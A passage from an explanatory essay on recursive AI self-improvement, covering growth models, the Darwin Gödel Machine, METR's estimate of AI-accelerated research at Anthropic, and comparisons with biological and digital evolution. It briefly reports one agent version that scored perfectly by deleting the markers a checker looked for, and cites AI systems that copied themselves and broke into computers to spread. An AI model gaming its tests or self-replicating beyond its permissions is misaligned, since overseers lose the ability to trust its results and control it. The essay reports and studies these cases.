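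They ran many simulations with different values. In about 60 percent of them, AI made at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year. In about 20 percent, it made at least ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their result is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's timescale of days or seconds, but more dramatic than what Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect. Erdil and Barnett doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold.

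Even a research return above 1 may not last, because AI may improve only part of the process. Suppose two kinds of computation each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if that half becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other half. They estimate that to sustain acceleration, each extra point on a common index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The recent gain was about 9 percent per point, though it seems to be rising.

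A shortage of computing power can also slow improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many past improvements in algorithms work best, or only, on very large computers. If so, better algorithms bring smaller and smaller gains until someone builds more hardware. This is a stronger objection to a software explosion in a single data center than to the seed, which can build more computers and run more experiments.

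*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such loops. In its model, progress in one field helps research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. A simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors reaches a singularity within six years. This supports the idea that several loops together can overcome diminishing returns. By Ord's argument, however, the simulation would not reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds in those loops had a minimum length.

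Even weak returns would make the seed's descendants far more capable than the seed over centuries, though a sudden explosion requires strong returns. In the first table, a machine with r = 0.5 becomes 256 times as capable in three centuries, although its percentage growth rate falls the whole time.

### The shape depends on the measure

Whether growth counts as linear, exponential or super-exponential also depends on how one measures capability. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. On that basic measure, a player who is twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them. When chess programs gain the same number of Elo points every year, their growth is linear on the Elo scale but exponential on the basic measure. Both descriptions are correct, and it is unclear which scale is more natural. For intelligence in general,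 there is no agreement even on what to measure.

Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice of measure. If A reaches infinity on some date, so does log A. A measure with an upper limit, however, stays finite. Suppose the seed's first furnace wastes 40 percent of its heat, and each new version wastes half as much as the last. The metal smelted per unit of wasted heat more than doubles each time and can grow forever. The share of heat that does useful work rises from 60 percent to 80, 90 and 95, but can never pass 100. If the rounds shortened as in Solomonoff's series, the metal smelted per unit of wasted heat would reach infinity on a fixed date, when the furnace would waste no heat.

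Some measures of AI have the same weakness. The research organization METR measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take humans. Ord points out that a system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests. It could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. Unlimited efficiency would not amount to unlimited intelligence either, because current training methods work best where a computer can check the answers, and more computing power may not help much elsewhere.

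### From human speed to a plateau

Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum before intelligence reaches its ceiling. If each round then improves A by the same percentage, growth goes through four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This phase is super-exponential.
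3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. Improvements become harder to find or the system becomes too complex to improve easily, and A levels off at a plateau.

A simple equation for the last two phases is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the height of the plateau. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. Improvement is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows towards zero.

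While the process is under way, it would be difficult to tell which phase comes next. In the first table, the machines with exponents of 1 and 1.1 differ by less than 6 percent after ten years, although one of them is on course to reach infinity in a finite time (a singularity). Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming either. If A grows at a rate of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continues, growth is super-exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord therefore recommends tracking the generation time directly, along with how far it could still fall.

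The seed would skip the phase in which improvement runs at human speed, because the engineers are no longer involved. Its generation time would probably fall quickly for software and slowly for factories, so different parts of the machine could be in different phases at once. The plateau could be below the limit of what any intelligence could achieve, because some weakness in the machine's original design might stop growth early. Two seeds with different designs could therefore end up at very different levels.

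## What present AI systems show about self-improvement

Eurisko could not find good rules for improving itself, but some newer programs rewrite parts of their own code and then score higher on tests. AI companies also use their models for much of the work of building the next models. Neither case matches the seed, because people still take part in that work and other companies make the chips. Together, though, they are the best evidence on whether an artificial system can improve the process that makes it.

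### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold. It may change anything in the scaffold, such as the tools it uses to edit files, but not the language model itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with high scores have a better chance, and so do versions with few offspring.
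2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a change to the scaffold.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agent initially solved 20 percent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

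The method combines directed redesign with selection. The system is partly named after the "Gödel machine", an older theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so this system makes a plausible change and tests it. It keeps an archive of earlier versions because a change that lowers the score can be a step towards a much better version. Scores improved far less when every round had to build on the latest version.

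The researchers also tried a run in which the agent that made the changes stayed the same throughout. Scores still rose, but by less. This suggests that the changes made the agent better at changing itself as well as at solving the test problems, which is plausible because both tasks consist of editing code.

The 80 rounds are too few to show where the gains would level off. The gains probably have a ceiling, since a better scaffold can only bring out abilities that the language model already has, and Ord expects loops of this kind to run out of improvements quickly. The system also depends on reliable tests. In an experiment meant to stop the agent from pretending that it had used a tool, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

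*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving agents, describes several later systems that deal with some of these weaknesses. Self-Harness looks for weaknesses in its own scaffold and runs regression tests on each repair to check that what worked before still works. Meta-Harness searches for better scaffold code using the code, scores and detailed records of earlier attempts. Continual Harness changes its instructions, memory and skills while it works, without restarting.

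Other systems change the language model too. R-Zero alternates between training one model to set problems and training another to solve them. Absolute Zero also makes up its own training problems, and checks the answers by running code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that Google uses to train the language model inside AlphaEvolve. These systems aren't limited by a fixed model, but they work best where a program can check the result.

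### Better products and better improvers

Liu and colleagues separate the thing that changes from the mechanism that changes it, which they call the improver. In slightly simplified notation, a round of improvement is

X_(k+1) = I_k(X_k, F_k)

Here X_k is version k of whatever the system is improving, and F_k is the feedback on how well it works. I_k is the improver, which proposes changes, tests them, and chooses which to keep. If X is a furnace, the furnace gets better but the improver stays the same. Recursive self-improvement requires X to include the improver, so that I_(k+1) is better than I_k at finding the next change.

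A series of better products is therefore weak evidence of a better improver. Suppose a fixed program tries a hundred random changes to an agent every night and keeps the best one. The agent could improve for months even though the program never changes. A fairer test would give an old improver and a new one the same agent and the same number of trials, then compare the gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run is a rough version of this test.

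Gains must also last, and Liu and colleagues list several ways to lose them. A change to one component can interfere with another, and errors can build up from round to round. Memory can fill with outdated advice, and a growing set of tools can become hard to search. A system may write a useful new procedure that its own language model fails to follow. Some systems find a better design in a limited search and then stop, and some adapt only within a single session. Evidence about the seed has to come from changes that later, separate runs inherit.

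The survey arranges the research into seven milestones. In the first, a system corrects a single answer but doesn't retain the correction after the task. In later ones, it retrains its model, rewrites its scaffold, builds its own practice environments and automates the feedback. The agent and its environment then improve together, and in the last milestone the system improves the process by which it improves itself. Even in the first, models that correct their own answers without outside evidence sometimes make them worse.

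### How much of its own code Claude writes

An AI company improves its models through the combined work of its staff, computers and current models. Anthropic has published figures on how much of this work its model Claude now does. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. The amount was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer.

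According to Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic. In May 2026 it succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task is close to real self-improvement, since faster training code helps build the next model. But a speedup on one fixed piece of code does not mean that whole training runs became 52 times as fast.

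Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because coding is only part of research and a model can write longer programs than a person would. Anthropic writes that the factor of eight "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still concluded from standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

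A randomized trial would be better evidence, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, but more and more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so nobody could say reliably how long each task had taken.

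By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that estimate because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR, an outside organization, to examine the question that same month. They say METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The invitation led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

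Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

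| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | about 2 times |

The main analysis has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. In its overall judgement, the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and not all members agreed with the conclusion. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

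METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. They thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as the biggest. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new kind of model can raise scores quickly whether or not AI did the research behind it.

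A single jump could also be mistaken for a lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and suspected a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This fits the points quite well. Progress would still have accelerated, though by less, and the newer unreleased models make it less likely that a jump alone explains the data.

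The assessment's greatest weakness is that readers cannot check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It did so because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's staff neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

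Some of Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report estimated the acceleration at just under a factor of two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

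The evidence for some acceleration is good, and a doubling is a reasonable central estimate. The claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on the judgement of people who saw evidence that nobody else can examine.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the work

If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the argument. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth per year, for a total of two. Doubling the total means four units. If computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast as before.

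Software research in turn needs both labor and computers for experiments. If they are equally important, a simple economic model makes the speed of research proportional to

√(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, doing research three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the earlier steps and gets a range of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that AI makes each researcher's labor about ten times as productive. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, without the need to divide the work among nine extra colleagues and keep them all informed.

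In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This agrees with the calculation but doesn't strongly support it, since employees voted with emoji and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting figure, which is how much progress has sped up. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the same steps give about 2.6 times the labor, and if it is three times as fast, they give 25 times.

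Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks there may be less than a year left, and notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reads the finding as covering the next year. But one year of faster progress cannot show which growth curve a laboratory is on. The square-root relationship is another reason for caution, since a hundred times as much labor with the same computers would make software research only ten times as fast.

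### The work that people still do

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, while engineers direct and review it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. People still decide which experiments are worth running and what to do with the results. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers reported "signs of life", or early results that suggest it could soon.

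Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested some of the missing abilities for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, such as coding. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every four months. Models did less well on tasks that need judgement. The researchers asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

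The difference probably comes from how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as in programming and much of mathematics. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. The weakness in designing tests is particularly important for self-improvement, because without a good test the improver cannot tell whether a new version is better than the old one.

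### Klainerman's objections and the new mathematics

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improve parts of their own machinery, but denies that doing so under human direction comes close to a self-sustaining process. Similarly, biologists can make many of a cell's components from ordinary chemicals, but nobody has assembled them into a cell that lives and reproduces. Reactions that work well separately can interfere with each other. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield.

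Klainerman's comparison is useful, but AI companies do not have to start from separate parts. They already have a complete, working process for producing better models, which people help run. They can automate one step at a time and return a step to people if the results get worse. Biologists cannot start with a half-artificial cell and do the rest of its chemistry by hand. This makes full automation easier than the comparison implies, but METR's results on judgement suggest that the last steps are harder than the earlier ones.

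Klainerman also doubts that this kind of improvement can produce new concepts. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on a goal people have chosen. But nobody can write down a goal whose pursuit would have led to calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics, since those discoveries changed the questions people were asking. So a system could become extremely good within its framework and never leave it. Klainerman expects people, rather than AI agents, to keep making the improvements that need new ideas.

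On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve it, so it is no longer plausible that AI can only repeat what its training texts contain. As many as 10,000 agents worked together on the solution, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. In October, the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts, including work on the Riemann hypothesis.

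Klainerman replies that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. A proof of a famous conjecture may contain a new idea like Galois's, or it may extend known methods or work through an enormous number of cases. Counting the problems AI has solved does not show which of these it has been doing. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would surpass people at mathematics within a few years and would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman considers the prediction irresponsible.

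The new proofs weaken the objection but don't remove it. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, and people posed the problems. But the seed could improve a great deal without discovering anything like Galois's theory. It could measure how much heat a furnace wastes or how many working chips a production line makes, and thousands of small improvements would add up. Three centuries of progress would probably require new concepts too, because some advances, such as the move from vacuum tubes to chips, can't be made by tuning an existing design.

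### From software to hardware

Nearly all this evidence is about software. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a program on computers that people built. Anthropic's models help train their successors on chips that other companies make. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI does contribute to chip design. Google has reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to simplify a circuit in one of the company's AI chips, but engineers checked the circuit, and making the chip still requires a factory.

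In von Neumann's scheme, a device D could work out changes to the machine and write them into its description. Present AI systems make it much easier to believe that such a device could improve itself, at least where it can test the results. They are not evidence that the machine could improve its constructor, the part that digs, smelts and builds.

The constructor would also be much slower and riskier to improve than a coding agent. A coding agent can try a change within hours and return to the archived version if the new one fails. The seed might need years to build a chip factory to a new plan and find out whether it works, and keeping the old factory running in the meantime would take far more resources than storing an old program.

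## How fast it would evolve compared with living things

A factory that needs years to test a new design would improve more slowly than a coding agent, but it could still evolve faster than living things. A common claim is that machines would evolve thousands or millions of times faster. Robert Freitas, who later worked on NASA's lunar factory, estimated the factor in *Xenology* (1979), a book on extraterrestrial life. He put it at one million to ten million for machines in charge of their own evolution.

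### Freitas's comparison

The estimate compares the growth of memory capacity in machines and in brains. Freitas wrote that the total memory of the machines on Earth had grown from a few thousand bits to about ten trillion over roughly a century, a ten-billionfold rise. Brains had needed about a billion years for a similar rise, from primitive animals to humans. That is about ten million times as long, and Freitas gave a range of one million to ten million.

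Comparing gains in physical power gives a smaller factor. In a thousand years, people went from axes and shovels to Moon rockets and 95-ton earthmovers. Freitas thought a comparable gain in nature took 10 to 100 million years, when giant dinosaurs evolved from weaker ancestors, so the factor is 10,000 to 100,000. Horse breeding gives a similar factor. Breeders took about 300 years to produce a tiny horse that resembles an ancestor from 30 million years earlier.

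The memory figure has two serious flaws. It compares the combined memory of all machines with the brain of a single animal, so building a thousand more computers of the same kind would count as progress. Freitas also used it to estimate how fast machines would evolve if they directed their own evolution, but people designed nearly all of the computers counted. He used muscle power and horses for his estimate of evolution directed by people, so the hundredfold difference between the two estimates may come entirely from the choice of measure.

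The horses are also a strange example because they are alive. They show that animals can change 100,000 times faster than their long-term average when people breed them for one trait.

### Short periods look fast

Paleontologists measure rates of change in darwins. A trait that grows at one darwin becomes about 2.7 times as large in a million years. In 1983 Philip Gingerich compared several hundred published rates and found that they depended heavily on the length of time over which they were measured. In selection experiments that lasted a few years, the typical rate was nearly 60,000 darwins, enough to change a trait by about a quarter in less than four years. In fossils that spanned millions of years, it was about 0.08 darwins. Over long periods traits often stand still or change back, which lowers the average.

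Biological rates alone therefore differ by a factor of about 700,000, nearly as large as the factor between Freitas's machines and brains. On the same scale, Freitas's memory growth comes to about 230,000 darwins, only four times the rate in the selection experiments. The advantage of machines is mostly that they can sustain their growth for longer. Memory kept growing at that rate for a century. A trait that grew at 60,000 darwins for that long would end up about 400 times as large, and no breeder has come close to that.

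The archaeologist Charles Perreault made a fairer comparison in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012). He calculated how fast artifacts such as pottery and projectile points had changed, and compared these rates with those for animal bodies over similar periods. Cultural rates also fell as the period grew longer, which partly explains why recent technology seems to change so fast. After he adjusted for this effect and for the animals' generation times, culture still changed faster than biology. This is good evidence that designs people learn from each other change faster than bodies do, but it does not support a factor in the millions. The artifacts came from societies without engineering laboratories, so modern technology may well change faster than they did.

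### Generations, gains and inheritance

The speed of evolution has three parts, which multiply:

improvement per year = generations per year × useful change per generation × share of the change that is inherited

Bacteria do extremely well on the first part. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a little sugar. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the sugar runs out, so they go through about 6.6 generations a day, or about 2,400 a year. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can later thaw an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants.

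After 50,000 generations, or about 20 years, the bacteria grew roughly 70 percent faster than their ancestor in such contests. About half of that gain came in the first 2,000 generations, which took ten months. Progress then kept slowing, although the curve that best fits the data has no upper limit.

Suppose each yearly version of the self-replicating factory smelts 10 percent more ore than the last. Its gain per generation would be about 9,000 times the bacteria's average, but its gain per year would be only about four times theirs. In their first ten months, the bacteria improved faster than the factory would. The comparison is rough because smelting and growing are different abilities, but it shows that a long generation time can cancel much of a machine's advantage.

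Inheritance limits how fast bacteria evolve, because a useful mutation spreads only as descendants of the bacterium that has it crowd out the others. A factory could send a better furnace design by radio to every other factory. They could then rebuild their furnaces without waiting for a new generation, and software improvements would spread even faster.

### Blind variation and directed redesign

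In directed redesign, a designer who finds out why a furnace cracked can write down the cause, and every later designer can avoid the same mistake. Blind variation produces no such record when a bacterium dies of a bad mutation.

A designer can also change many parts at once. Suppose a hotter furnace would save fuel, but only with a new lining, a stronger fan and different controls, and any one of these alone would make the old furnace worse. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a copy, all three will appear together in about one copy in 10^18. A designer who understands furnaces can put all three in the next version.

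Biologists picture this problem as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Selection climbs the nearest hill and tends to stop at the top, even if a higher hill lies across the valley. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe how much this can matter in a standard model of evolution. If every site in the genome acts independently, a population always reaches the best possible genome, and from a random start it changes about three quarters of the sites on the way. If every site affects all the others, the population gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) helpful mutations, where L is the number of sites. For a bacterium with 5 million sites, that is about 17 mutations, or roughly one site in 300,000.

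Real organisms and factories are both somewhere between these extremes. Selection can also cross some valleys, because a harmful mutation sometimes survives long enough for another to make it useful. After about 31,500 generations in Lenski's experiment, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in its flasks all along. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, only bacteria from after about generation 20,000 evolved the ability again. Earlier mutations had apparently made it possible years before they were of any use for eating citrate.

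*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) quantifies the difference with a mathematical model. In the model, the environment changes so that a new behavior becomes best, and one individual in 10,000 already has it. The model calculates how many generations the population takes to lose 99 percent of its disadvantage.

- With selection alone, this takes about 145 generations. The first 125 remove 90 percent of the disadvantage, because the well-adapted individuals are so rare at the start.
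- If the others can also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned, it takes 22 generations. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The disadvantage shrinks with the square of the gap, so the gap has to fall to a tenth of its original size, and 0.9^22 is about 0.1.
- If each generation also tries out a new variant of its behavior before learning, it takes 6.2 generations. With ten variants to choose from, it takes 3.9.

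The designer needs about 1/23 as many generations as selection does, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model has no mutation, so if no individual had the best behavior at the start, selection alone would never produce it. The model also assumes that every variant the designer tries is a step in the right direction. Real designers often get the direction wrong, and a factory whose predictions were no better than guesses would be limited to blind variation.

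The two methods also work well together. Evolutionary search can find solutions that no designer would have thought of, including working circuits that nobody can explain. A machine could use directed redesign where it has good theories and evolutionary search elsewhere.

### How much selection can learn

Selection can gain only a limited amount of information per generation, because its only effect is on who leaves offspring and how many. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the useful information expressed in a species can grow in the long run by at most about

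log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

Suppose each pair has eight offspring and the population stays the same size. Two of the eight survive to breed, or one in four, so the limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per generation. A species gains one bit when, for example, it goes from an equal mix of blue and brown eyes to blue eyes only. If a generation lasts 25 years, the species could gain at most 24 bits in three centuries. The geneticist Motoo Kimura arrived at a similar limit in 1961, about one bit per generation for a population that can double in that time.

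The same reasoning applies to factories that rely on blind variation. Suppose they build 1,000 randomly altered copies a year, test them all, and use only the best one as the next design. Picking one out of 1,000 adds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information each year. Over 300 years, that is at most about 3,000 bits, roughly as much as 60 words of English text. Describing NASA's lunar factory would take 272 billion bits.

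The physicist David MacKay calculated a much higher limit in 1999 for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, each site in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. If the genome has 100 million sites that start at random, individuals typically differ from the average by about 5,000 good sites. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 4,000. Sex then mixes the survivors' genes, which restores the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much again. Without sex, the limit in the model is roughly one bit per generation.

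Worden calls MacKay's assumption that the effects of genes add up absurd. The effects multiply, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are. MacKay had died in 2016, so he could not reply.

Later work suggests that Worden's limit is too strict in general. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a broader limit:

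information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, C measures in bits how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when both parents go through selection. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 has a useful mutation. If only that individual may reproduce, the population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and C is also 6.6. That gain is a hundredth of what the formula allows. Weak selection over many generations can gain up to 100 times as much information for the same total C. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they left out chance, and so in effect considered only the less efficient kind of selection.

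Weak selection works best when many genes each have a small effect, which is common in real organisms. MacKay's assumption is therefore more reasonable for a trait like height than for a chain of enzymes. A factory has both kinds of trait. It could collect small savings in hundreds of separate machines at once, but a chip production line is more like the chain of enzymes, because one bad step ruins every chip.

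A designer can avoid these limits because it learns from more than whether its copies survive. One test of a furnace can produce thousands of temperature readings, which the designer can combine with a theory of heat flow to improve furnaces that nobody has built yet. Collecting the readings is still slow for some questions.

### Digital organisms that stop inventing

Computer programs can go through generations far faster than bacteria, so they are a good test of whether short generations are enough. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray designed around 1990, small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs evolved that copied themselves faster, followed by parasites that used other programs' copying code, and then hyper-parasites that exploited the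 parasites. Some programs became immune, and some cooperated.

Tierra eventually produced only small variations on what it already had, much as Barricelli's numbers had done in the 1950s. In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard used the same statistics to compare artificial worlds with the fossil record. New adaptations kept accumulating in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds.

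Avida, a later system, suggests what is missing. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains that Avida's organisms are sequences of instructions that run on their own virtual processors, and that an experimenter can reward some of them for particular abilities. In a 2003 study, Lenski and several colleagues rewarded programs for doing logical operations on numbers. The hardest was to check, digit by digit, whether two numbers were equal. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only that operation did. Some of the successful lines had gone through mutations that were harmful at the time.

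Fast generations therefore achieve little without a path of rewarded steps, and progress stops when the path ends. Researchers disagree about what would keep evolution going. One candidate is a major transition, in which separate organisms join into a larger one that reproduces as a unit, as single cells did when they formed animals. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) presents one view that these transitions are accidents that might never have happened, and another that they are bound to occur wherever evolution is open-ended.

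The factory operates in the physical world, which offers far more to discover than a few thousand instructions in a computer's memory, so it is less likely to stall. It could still run out of improvements, as the programs did, if it ranks its copies only by tons of steel.

### The argument about evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI could soon begin a major evolutionary transition of its own. They published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in the journal PNAS in April 2026. By evolvable AI they mean systems that copy themselves with inherited differences and undergo selection. They suggest in the abstract that such systems could become a "Life 2.0".

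The paper separates a breeder scenario, in which people choose which systems to copy, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems compete without human control and whatever spreads best survives. It gives several reasons why either could be faster than biology. An AI system can write what it has learned into its copies. Developers can already merge two trained models, or add a small trained module to an existing one, so separate lines can share improvements. A system that can program can also look for useful code in public libraries instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues compare this to the way bacteria pick up antibiotic-resistance genes from other species.

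Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The mechanisms are real, and most are already in use. They explain why evolution in software could be fast, but not how fast, and they apply much less to furnaces and mines.

The paper also argues that human-level intelligence, the usual milestone, may be less critical than the point when AI becomes complex enough to evolve towards still greater complexity. That point is von Neumann's threshold applied to software. The philosopher Boudry quotes the paper's argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

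Boudry replies that present systems are still in the breeder scenario. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, people chose the programming tests that determine which versions have offspring. He also thinks that dangerous abilities take a long time to evolve. He says the virus behind COVID-19 came from a line that had been under selection in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has no such history. This is a fair point about blind variation but a weaker one about directed redesign, because a system that can design an ability does not need to wait for it to evolve.

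In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to make copies. They accept that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution, but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

### Building, testing and rare failures

The fastest recent examples of AI progress needed no physical test. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours and took another 17 to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. Building and testing a new chip factory takes longer than that.

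Many factories can test different designs at once, and good simulations can reject most bad designs before anyone builds them. But a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it uses, and new materials or processes need new measurements.

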